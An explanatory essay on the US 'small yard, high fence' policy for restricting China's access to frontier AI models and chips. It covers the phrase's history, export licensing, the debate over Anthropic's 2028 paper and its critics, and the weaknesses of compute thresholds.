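# The "small yard, high fence" approach to China's access to frontier AI models

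## What "small yard, high fence" means and where it came from

In American technology policy, "small yard, high fence" means strictly restricting a few technologies of military importance and leaving the rest open to trade. The yard is the set of restricted technologies, and the height of the fence is how strict the restrictions are. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, adopted the phrase to describe the Biden administration's controls on technology exports to China, which at first covered mainly advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. American policy has since extended to AI models, particularly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Here the approach means keeping China from using or copying frontier models without cutting off trade in AI as a whole.

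### The two halves of the formula

Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, defines the small yard as controls on only the most sensitive technologies, and the high fence as tight restrictions on those technologies. These are separate choices, and a government can get either one wrong. Robert Gates (2010), in *Export-Control Reform*, a speech he gave as defence secretary, complained of what amounts to a wide yard with a low fence. The US government was reviewing tens of thousands of applications to export to EU and NATO countries, including applications for the latches and lug nuts of fighter jets whose sale it had already cleared, and was approving well over 95 percent of them.

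Under "small yard, high fence", whether a Chinese laboratory can buy an American chip or subscribe to an American model depends on the item. Free trade would let it buy anything American companies were willing to sell, while an outright ban would let it buy nothing. Sullivan stressed that the policy was not a ban in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, an April 2023 speech at the Brookings Institution in Washington. He denied Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade", said the chip controls covered a narrow slice of technology, and pointed out that trade between the two countries had set a record the year before. Some of his listeners wanted a ban. In *Reactions to National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Brookings speech*, Oren Cass praised Sullivan's scepticism about markets but thought he had failed to follow it through, and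 argued that the United States needed to decouple its economy from China's.

### Where the phrase came from

The exact phrase has been used in the debate over China since at least October 2018, when Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, two analysts of Chinese technology policy, published *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage* in *Foreign Affairs*. The first Trump administration was then considering visa limits for Chinese science students, wider export controls and closer scrutiny of joint research. Laskai and Sacks accepted that Chinese firms stole intellectual property and that some investments needed blocking. But they opposed forcing the two countries' technology sectors apart, because American chipmakers paid for much of their research with profits earned in China and ideas had begun to flow in both directions. They recommended being selective about what to protect and aggressive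 in protecting it, and credited the phrase to Gates.

Sacks repeated the phrase and its attribution before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in May 2019, and added some tests for what belongs in the yard. The technology should be essential to military systems, not just usable in them. Few experts outside the United States and like-minded countries should already understand it. The United States should also be ahead in it, with no supplier in a country that lacks similar controls. She declined to offer a list because, she said, nobody can know in advance which technologies will be crucial.

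Gates is rightly credited with the idea, but he may not have coined the phrase. The prepared text of his 2010 speech refers to "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items" and does not mention a yard. He had formed this view at the CIA in the 1980s, where his staff tracked so many controlled goods that they spent their time on things anyone could buy at RadioShack, an electronics chain. He also wanted items to drop to a lower level of control as they became less sensitive, which later versions of the slogan tend to leave out. Abramson's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* reports that people often summed up the Obama administration's plan as "higher fences around fewer items". It traces parts of the plan to a 2009 study by the National Academy of Sciences, whose committee Gates had co-chaired until he became defense secretary in December 2006.

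Even that version was twenty years old. On 2 May 1990 Marlin Fitzwater (1990), press secretary to President George H. W. Bush, announced proposals that would build "higher fences around fewer goods". He put the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests it was already in use. The proposals went to CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed what not to sell to communist countries. Washington wanted to delete 30 of the 120 categories on CoCom's industrial list and narrow another 13. According to a later statement by Fitzwater, the members went further, cutting the list by a third in June 1990 and then halving what remained. The idea behind the phrase is older still. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (Lachica and Browning, 1988) describes a CoCom meeting in January 1988 at which the members agreed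 to control fewer items and spend more on policing them.

Officials used the image in 1990 and 2010 to shorten a list they thought too long, but Sullivan used it to announce new restrictions. He gave the reasoning, without the phrase, at a summit on emerging technologies on 16 September 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of a rival, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Sullivan tied the phrase to those controls on 12 October, in a speech on the new National Security Strategy (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said think tanks and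 universities had cited the concept for years, and "We are now implementing it." The yard had to contain the chokepoints, meaning the inputs to foundational technologies that a rival cannot easily get elsewhere.

The September and October speeches are in tension. Gates's plan set a point at which ageing products would leave the yard, but a government that wants the largest possible lead has no obvious point at which to release them. Paul Triolo goes further in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, arguing that officials made the yard enormous from the start by calling computing, biotechnology and clean energy national security imperatives. That reading is a little unfair, because the September speech listed those fields mainly as places to invest and named only chips for export controls. But the yard did grow, and Sullivan's 2026 essay counts controls on biotechnology equipment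 and limits on American investment in Chinese quantum computing as examples of the approach.

### What a frontier model is made of

A frontier model is a very large neural network. Such networks differ mostly in their weights, the numbers they learned in training. A computer shows the network a passage of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked problems, feedback, and tasks that a program can check. The process takes thousands of specialised chips, often tens of thousands, working together for weeks or months. It also takes the electricity to power them, a great deal of data, and engineers who know how to keep such a run from failing.

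Running the finished model takes much less compute, as engineers call computing power. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and running at about two per weight for each token that the model reads or writes. Take a model with 100 billion weights, all of them in use at every step, and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

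- training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations
- running: 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token

The developer would have to process 30 trillion tokens with this model before running it cost as much as training it. Someone who obtains the weights avoids the training cost and needs only enough chips to serve the intended users. Serving millions of people or thousands of automated agents still takes a lot of chips, which is why American officials came to care about hardware for running models as well as for training them.

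### How export licensing works

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence to send or release an item to certain places or people. In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of weapons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of "dual-use" items, such as chips and AI models, which have both civilian and military uses. Other departments, including Defense, help review the applications BIS receives.

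An exporter must check whether an item is on the control list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. If those facts mean a licence is required, the exporter applies to BIS, which approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions. For some destinations BIS announces a "presumption of denial", which means applicants should expect a refusal. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence for goods other buyers can get freely, and Triolo counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added since 2022. The foreign direct product rule extends American control to some goods made abroad with American technology, which can include chips made in Taiwan.

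BIS usually acts by publishing a rule that binds everyone. It can also send one company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for specified exports. A letter is quick and needs no public notice, so competitors and customers may learn of it only from the company.

### Four ways to get frontier capability

A Chinese company or ministry has four routes to the capabilities of an American frontier model, and restricting one leaves the other three open.

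The simplest kind of access is hosted access, where people use the model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface. They get answers and finished work, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider knows which account is making each request and can refuse service or cut the account off later.

A thief might copy a model's weights from the developer's servers, an employee might leak them, or the developer might publish them. A model whose weights anyone may download is called open-weight, and no one can withdraw it afterwards. Whoever holds the weights can run the model privately with enough suitable chips, and can train it further to remove the developer's safeguards.

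Distillation falls between using a model and owning one. A rival sends many questions to a hosted model and trains its own model on the answers, which gives the new model some of the original's abilities. This requires access to the original and some compute, though less than developing the same abilities from scratch. It is hard to police because the questions can look like ordinary customer use.

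Finally, the rival can build an equal model itself. This takes researchers, data and above all chips, which it can own or rent. Renting computing power in a data centre abroad, known as remote access to chips, lets a Chinese developer use hardware that it could not lawfully import. The staff can be small. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had 139 engineers and researchers by Triolo's count when it released its R1 model in January 2025, compared with more than a thousand research staff at OpenAI.

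Chip controls mainly limit China's ability to build AI models and to run stolen or published weights at scale. They do not stop a person in Shanghai from using an American model online. A laboratory with enough chips can get around rules on hosted models or weights by building its own model.

### Why a model is not a machine tool

CoCom's best-known failure concerned machine tools. In the 1980s, subsidiaries of Toshiba in Japan and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik in Norway illegally sold the Soviet Union machines that, as Lachica and Browning report, helped its navy make nuclear submarines stealthier. The breach was serious, but export controls can deal with this kind of sale. Machine tools are heavy, factory-built objects that travel by ship and that inspectors can find, and selling one does not produce a second. The 1990 proposals could sort them by how accurately they position a part, down to two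 or three microns, and such a threshold stays meaningful for years.

A model differs on each count. At two bytes per weight, the 100-billion-weight example above is a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive, and the thousandth copy costs no more than the first. A customer can also use a model in another country without moving the file. Only text crosses the border, so it is unclear what the "export" is. Sacks described part of this problem to Congress in 2019, saying that it is virtually impossible to control the spread of AI code once it is published. Unpublished weights are easier to guard until they leak.

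Models also become outdated quickly. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of similar strength. Even the hardware behind the models changes too fast for older-style export controls. Triolo observes that the technical limits in early export rules hardly changed from year to year, while BIS had to revise its first AI-chip limits within twelve months. A fence around a model can therefore protect a lead time, the period before a rival has an adequate equivalent. Under Sacks's third test, the model should leave the yard when that period ends.

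### Outline of events, October 2022 to November 2026

Triolo supplies most of the dates up to February 2026.

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and supercomputing equipment.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the limits after Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, redesigns its products to fit under them.
- December 2024: BIS adds controls on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment.
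- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which extends licensing to the weights of the strongest closed models and which the Trump administration abandons in May.
- April 2025: China begins to license exports of seven rare earth elements, and BIS sends is-informed letters to Nvidia, AMD and Intel about chips it had previously let through.
- October 2025: China widens its rare-earth controls, then suspends the expansion.
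- January 2026: BIS adopts a more flexible licensing policy for AI chips bound for China, though by late February it has approved no exports of Nvidia's H200.
- June 2026: the US government issues an order on two named models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- November 2026: a new BIS rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

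## The case for restricting only the strongest models

People who favour restricting frontier models have different goals. In testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, named two, which are to keep American technology from supporting China's military and to keep American frontier models ahead in performance. Others want bargaining leverage, or want the rest of the world to keep buying American AI. A measure that serves one of these goals may do nothing for another, or may hinder it.

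### Four goals and the restrictions that serve them

Preventing military and intelligence use means controlling access for particular customers. BIS can require licences for sales to firms linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), model providers can close suspicious accounts, and developers can guard their weights against theft. These measures leave ordinary Chinese companies alone, but the PLA buys AI from those companies. Its purchases include DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. An American supplier can therefore refuse to sell to the PLA and still sell chips to the laboratory whose model the PLA uses.

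Preserving lead time requires blocking Chinese civilian laboratories, too, from all four routes to frontier capability, and keeping chipmaking machines from their suppliers. Withholding a model that China can already match would not serve this goal.

Washington gains bargaining leverage only from a restriction that Beijing wants lifted and that Washington would be willing to lift. Limits on chips and hosted access qualify, but limits on weights that are already public do not. Bargaining is hard to combine with preserving a lead, because trading chips for concessions gives up some of the lead the chip controls were protecting.

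Keeping other countries on American technology requires few restrictions outside China, with conditions to stop buyers passing chips along. Anthropic asks for this in its paper. A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, criticised treating AI as a trade good to spread around the world. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves, deny them to outsiders, and admit other countries as they met its standards. This goes further than a small yard, under which a neutral country could buy most American technology without taking sides. The coalition is meant to put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage.

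### Amodei's argument from DeepSeek

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei argued for concentrating on chips. Some commentators had concluded that the export controls were failing. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers were learning to do more with less computing power.

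Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the existing trend predicted a cheap model. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, was also weaker than the previous year's American models, a gap he estimated was worth about a factor of two in training cost. On those estimates, a model costing an eighth as much as the American ones would have been on trend.

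Amodei argues that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend as much as before, or more, to get a smarter model. Better efficiency therefore makes each chip more valuable, and the company with more chips stays ahead. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth roughly $1 billion. He conceded that smugglers can hide trade on that scale, but said they would struggle to hide ten or a hundred times as much. The controls could therefore determine whether the United States and China both had such systems (a "bipolar" world) or only the United States and its allies did (a "unipolar" one). In a footnote, he added that the aim was to prevent military dominance and that China should still share in the scientific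 and medical benefits of AI.

One of Dario Amodei's expectations has not held up well. He thought several companies could build good reasoning models only because the method was new, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". But in July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to American frontier performance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to Chinese laboratories getting round the controls. That may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, since one could attribute a wide gap to the controls and a narrow one to loopholes in them.

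### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its 2028 paper on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip controls. The Decoder noted the timing in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

1. Transformative AI, which Anthropic likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center", will probably have arrived by 2028.
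2. The political systems that produce the strongest AI will shape the rules for its use. If the Chinese Communist Party leads, it can automate repression that has so far depended on human enforcers, and it can put new military capabilities into the field within weeks.
3. Compute largely decides who leads. More of it allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and to AI systems that help build their successors.
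4. The United States and its allies have far more compute. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier through talent, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation.
5. If Washington closes those channels now, it may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If it does not, the two countries will be neck and neck in 2028.
6. A lead of that size would give democracies time to set rules, ease the pressure on companies to skimp on safety, and make useful safety talks with China more likely.

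Anthropic therefore wants tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres. It also wants action against distillation and support for exports of American AI to other countries.

The range of 12 to 24 months is closer to a target than a forecast. Anthropic says the American lead is now "at least several months" but does not calculate how closing the loopholes would extend it to one or two years. With such a lead, it says, China would have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the capabilities that American laboratories released in 2028.

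The sixth step combines two ideas that need separate support. The first is that a lead gives a country time to be cautious. In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that a country two years ahead can spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. This requires nothing from Beijing, but American companies would have to spend the six months on safety while racing one another. Amodei answered that a law can bind all the companies at once, which is impossible between rival states.

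The other idea is that a large American lead improves the prospects for engagement with China. Anthropic asserts this on the grounds that the lead gives Washington influence and leverage, but it cites no case in which this has happened. Amodei gave a different account in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He supported dialogue with China without much optimism, and thought that strong evidence of AI systems acting against human interests might make more collaboration possible. On that view, China would come to talks because both sides could see a danger, and the size of the American lead would matter little.

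Events since the paper came out do not settle the matter. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, with coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps. The same essay called on Washington to keep powerful chips from China. China's commerce ministry reacted with hostility, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Yet that month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The chip controls evidently did not rule out talks, but nobody has shown that the American lead helped bring those talks about.

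### Which premises Ding's critique reaches

About two weeks after the paper appeared, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, responded in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded and compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma. Some of his objections are much stronger than others.

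Ding is right that Anthropic asserts its timetable without arguing for it. Amodei had predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027, the new paper moved the date to 2028, and Anthropic did not explain the change. Ding jokes that the technology is always two years away. But a delay of a year or so is weak evidence that the prediction is badly wrong, and by September 2026 Amodei was reporting that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build newer AI.

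The policy depends heavily on timing, as does much of the disagreement between Ding and Amodei about export controls. Ding points out that controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips, which is a bigger drawback if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power. Amodei agrees about the chips, and told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. But he called such a span "almost irrelevant" because the critical years would be over by 2030.

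Ding's strongest objection is to Anthropic's claim that armies can field new AI capabilities in weeks. In his research on more than ten general-purpose technologies, adoption took decades. Electricity changed armed forces slowly, and mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic's evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where developers have cut the time to build and test new equipment to weeks, but Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in the drones used there. His objection is weaker for hacking. An intelligence agency can use a model that finds and exploits software flaws as soon as it can run the model, without new factories or retrained troops. Ding sees some validity in Anthropic's warning that the Chinese government could have been first to get a model like Mythos Preview, which can find such flaws on its own. But he doubts that AI will help attackers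 more than defenders.

He also disputes the idea that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good as America's. Businesses in China use cloud computing at half the American rate. If China is slow to put technology to use, nearly matching American models would make it less dangerous than Anthropic supposes, and a long American lead would be worth less.

Ding treats the effect on safety as an open question. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that when developers keep their progress secret, adding competitors increases risk at low levels of capability but can reduce it at high ones. He adds that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if monitoring through the chips becomes a useful way to verify an agreement. He allows that this tradeoff might be worthwhile but says Anthropic should have acknowledged it.

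His reply on distillation misses the point. He argues that Anthropic is poorly placed to complain about copying because it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it pirated half a million books. Anthropic may be a hypocrite, but that has no bearing on whether Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. Chan's objection is better. He argues that distillation improves a model only so far, and that the published research of Chinese laboratories contains real innovations.

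None of Ding's seven points contradicts the claim that a shortage of chips holds Chinese laboratories back. Chinese executives have complained of the shortage themselves. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem but bans on advanced chips were. Ding's critique therefore does not refute the claim that export controls can slow China. It is a stronger argument against the claims that the next two years will be decisive and that a large lead will produce safer AI.

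### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic makes money by selling access to closed models. Chinese laboratories compete with it by giving away similar models, and they can use distillation to copy part of what Anthropic sells. Controls that weaken those laboratories would help Anthropic even if they did nothing for national security.

Anthropic's commercial interests do not all favor restrictions. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that in September 2025 the company became the only frontier company to refuse service to majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, a policy that presumably loses it customers. Anthropic's opponents also have interests at stake, especially Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China. Anthropic's conflict of interest matters most where outsiders cannot check its claims, such as its counts of fraudulent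 Chinese accounts.

The suspicion intensified in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restricting open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

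Amodei rejected the ban in a statement on Anthropic's website, arguing that it would reduce neither of the two dangers he described. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than America's, and the models American firms choose to run have no effect on that. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the army and the security services. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models, but they are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses". He wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and that this had never been his goal.

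He instead backed chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He did not share the signatories' confidence that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and said the opposite might be true in some fields, such as biology. He also accepted that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's consent.

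Amodei draws the yard narrowly. He would restrict what Chinese laboratories can obtain but leave Americans free to use what those laboratories give away. Anthropic's own sales policy is much broader, since it refuses to sell Chinese-owned firms any of its models, including the weak ones.

### Why advocates stop short of a total ban

The plainest reason to restrict only the strongest models is that broader bans cost more money. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul (2026) estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American firms more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. That figure covers far more than AI, but narrower bans would also cost firms sales. Amodei told ChinaTalk that there was no reason to stop selling games consoles to China, because a ban that broad would cost too much for a policy meant to be targeted. McFaul, a former US ambassador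 to Russia, also sees trade as a source of influence, because Chinese leaders with more to lose have more reason not to invade Taiwan.

A broad ban also creates customers for Chinese suppliers. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41 percent, according to figures Chan gave Congress. He concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. The existing controls have already shifted demand to Chinese suppliers, which counts against them too. A total ban would extend this effect to products that China still buys from American companies and has had less reason to replace.

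McFaul expects that splitting up the semiconductor industry would hurt firms in friendly countries, Taiwan above all. He also thinks AI research benefits from some contact between American and Chinese scientists. Restrictions based on nationality can even harm the laboratories they are meant to protect. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, report that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Many of them will have become citizens or permanent residents, so a rule against foreign nationals would exclude a smaller share.

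The last reason is that restricting only the strongest models leaves a government with further restrictions to threaten in later negotiations. A government that has already banned everything can only offer to lift the ban, and that offer loses value as the other side learns to manage without the goods. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a similar case. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it, although it was better than any Chinese chip they could get.

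### Wider denial

McFaul writes that several strategists close to President Trump favour a sharp or even complete break with the Chinese economy. For AI, the best argument for a wider yard is that narrow limits encourage evasion. The H800, one of the chips Nvidia redesigned to fit under the 2022 limits, had slower connections to other chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic noticed quite early that developers could train models in ways that got round the slower connections, yet Chinese firms could buy the H800 until October 2023. Although he supports targeted controls, he then wanted to ban the H20 as well, a chip poorly suited to training, because reasoning models need so much computing power to run.

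General-purpose models are also hard to restrict by use. A laboratory can sell the same model to a hospital and an air force, so a rule that allows only the hospital to buy it depends on knowing where the model goes next. And a model just below today's limit may be as strong as last year's frontier model, which officials then thought too dangerous to share. Those who want wider denial accept lost sales to avoid making these distinctions. But they have no good answer to McFaul's point that developing countries will not join an American bloc when Chinese firms offer them cheaper goods.

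### Wider openness

Graylin, a fellow at Stanford, and Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence budget official, want to keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. They argue that three years of chip controls failed to create a lasting gap between American and Chinese AI. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Each time Washington cuts off access, they say, foreign governments and companies learn that relying on American AI is risky.

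Proponents also reject the claim that the United States must leave its AI companies unregulated because China does not regulate its own. China requires a security assessment before a company can offer a generative AI service to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. Proponents argue that a country that already reviews models before release is not racing recklessly, so the United States does not have to forgo regulation to stay ahead of it.

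Their case is stronger on trust than on technology. OpenRouter's users are developers who can easily switch to whatever is cheapest. Chan notes that American companies still earn far more from their models, and Anthropic says that Chinese open-weight models lag behind closed ones in business adoption. A narrow gap in 2026 also doesn't show how narrow it would have been without controls. China's filing system was built partly to control political content, and its existence doesn't prove that regulators test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

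### Cooperation in place of a race

Some critics think seeking a lead is itself dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States must keep up with China, but suggests that the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants could provoke Beijing. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were about to gain permanent superiority, they might attack Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development while they still could. Anthropic, by contrast, expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Which outcome is more likely may depend on whether Beijing expects any share of the benefits once the United States is ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently second.

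Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies can slow AI development only as far as their lead over China allows. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allowed, while trying to slow China down.

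Like Lifland, Amodei wants coordination with China, but he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland, meanwhile, keeps measures against China as a fallback. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. A two-year lead is more than enough if the work takes six months. But if it takes ten years, even the lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028 would run out long before the work was finished, and the United States would need China's agreement anyway.

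## Deciding which models and which users are restricted

An exporter needs a rule it can apply to a particular model and customer. Governments and companies have based such rules on four criteria: how much compute went into training the model, what dangerous things it can do, whether the customer would receive the weights or only hosted access, and the customer's location, nationality or ownership. Most rules combine several of these.

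### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. A company would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model anywhere in the world if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would by default deny applications for most destinations. The rule also applied to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. The law firm Steptoe describes the rule's provisions on weights as the first export controls of their kind.

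BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. Compute is also practical because developers budget for it before training starts, so they know early whether they will need a licence. BIS set the limit at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models would make it much easier to do things that threaten national security. The limit was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, so it affected no existing model. Within weeks, in February, the American company xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates took 4.6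 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

BIS left a good deal outside the fence:

- **Open-weight models.** BIS knew of none above the limit, and judged that for now their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks.
- **Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model.** Nobody would bother to steal one when a better model was free.
- **Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories.** They could keep weights anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, provided they met security standards.
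- **Hosted access.** BIS added no restrictions on using even the strongest models through an app or programming interface.

The exemption for weaker closed models would have automatically reduced the number of restricted models. After the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it would probably have exempted most American closed models. The list of allies caused more trouble because it included Germany and Japan but left out Poland and Portugal, both members of the EU and NATO.

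None of this took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and on 13 May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries that it had put in a second tier. BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out soon afterwards that the announcement did not itself change the regulations, which would formally remain in place until BIS published a formal notice.

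### Why a fixed compute limit catches more models every year

The largest training runs keep growing while a fixed limit stays put. If the limit was double the largest models of January 2025, those models took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the growth of the largest run at 4.6-fold a year. On that trend, the largest run would be:

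- January 2025: 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the limit
- January 2026: 2.3 × 10²⁶, about twice the limit
- January 2027: 1.1 × 10²⁷, about eleven times the limit

By 2027, a developer could train a model with a tenth of the leader's compute and still need a licence to export it. Many more companies can afford a training run of that size than can afford one as large as the leader's. Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The uncertainty is large, with the 2027 figure ranging from about 10 in its cautious scenario to about 80 in its aggressive one.

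Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reached a similar result with a different method. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of all training compute was used for models within a factor of ten of the largest. Two public models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP as of April 2025, and they forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before.

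The same growth in the number of covered models affects safety laws. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Covering more models means more paperwork under a safety law, but the result is worse in export control because officials end up restricting models that a Chinese customer can replace with equally good ones from another supplier.

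A fixed limit also misses more every year, because developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed falls threefold to sixtyfold a year. A capability that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would need about 10²⁵ two years later at the low rate, well under the limit, and about 3 × 10²² at the high rate. Officials could lower the limit to keep up, but they would not know how fast to lower it because the estimates vary so widely, and a lower limit would catch ordinary models in even greater numbers.

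Developers can also use compute after training, by having a model sample many answers and pick the best, or reason at length before replying. Such a model can do more than one would expect from its training compute. As an illustration, *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. None of the thresholds it reviews counts compute used while the model is running. Distillation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) create other gaps in the thresholds. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

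Finally, outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above the compute threshold. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. When Epoch AI used test scores to estimate the compute of models whose true figure it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An American exporter knows how much compute its own model took, but BIS would have to guess the figure for a foreign model whose developer keeps it secret.

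Kumar and Manning also tried a limit that moves with the frontier. If the yard contains every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, it covers a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with little or no upward trend. A moving limit suits a government that wants to preserve a lead, because it drops models that rivals have probably matched. It is much less suitable for a government worried about misuse, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after another company trains a bigger one.

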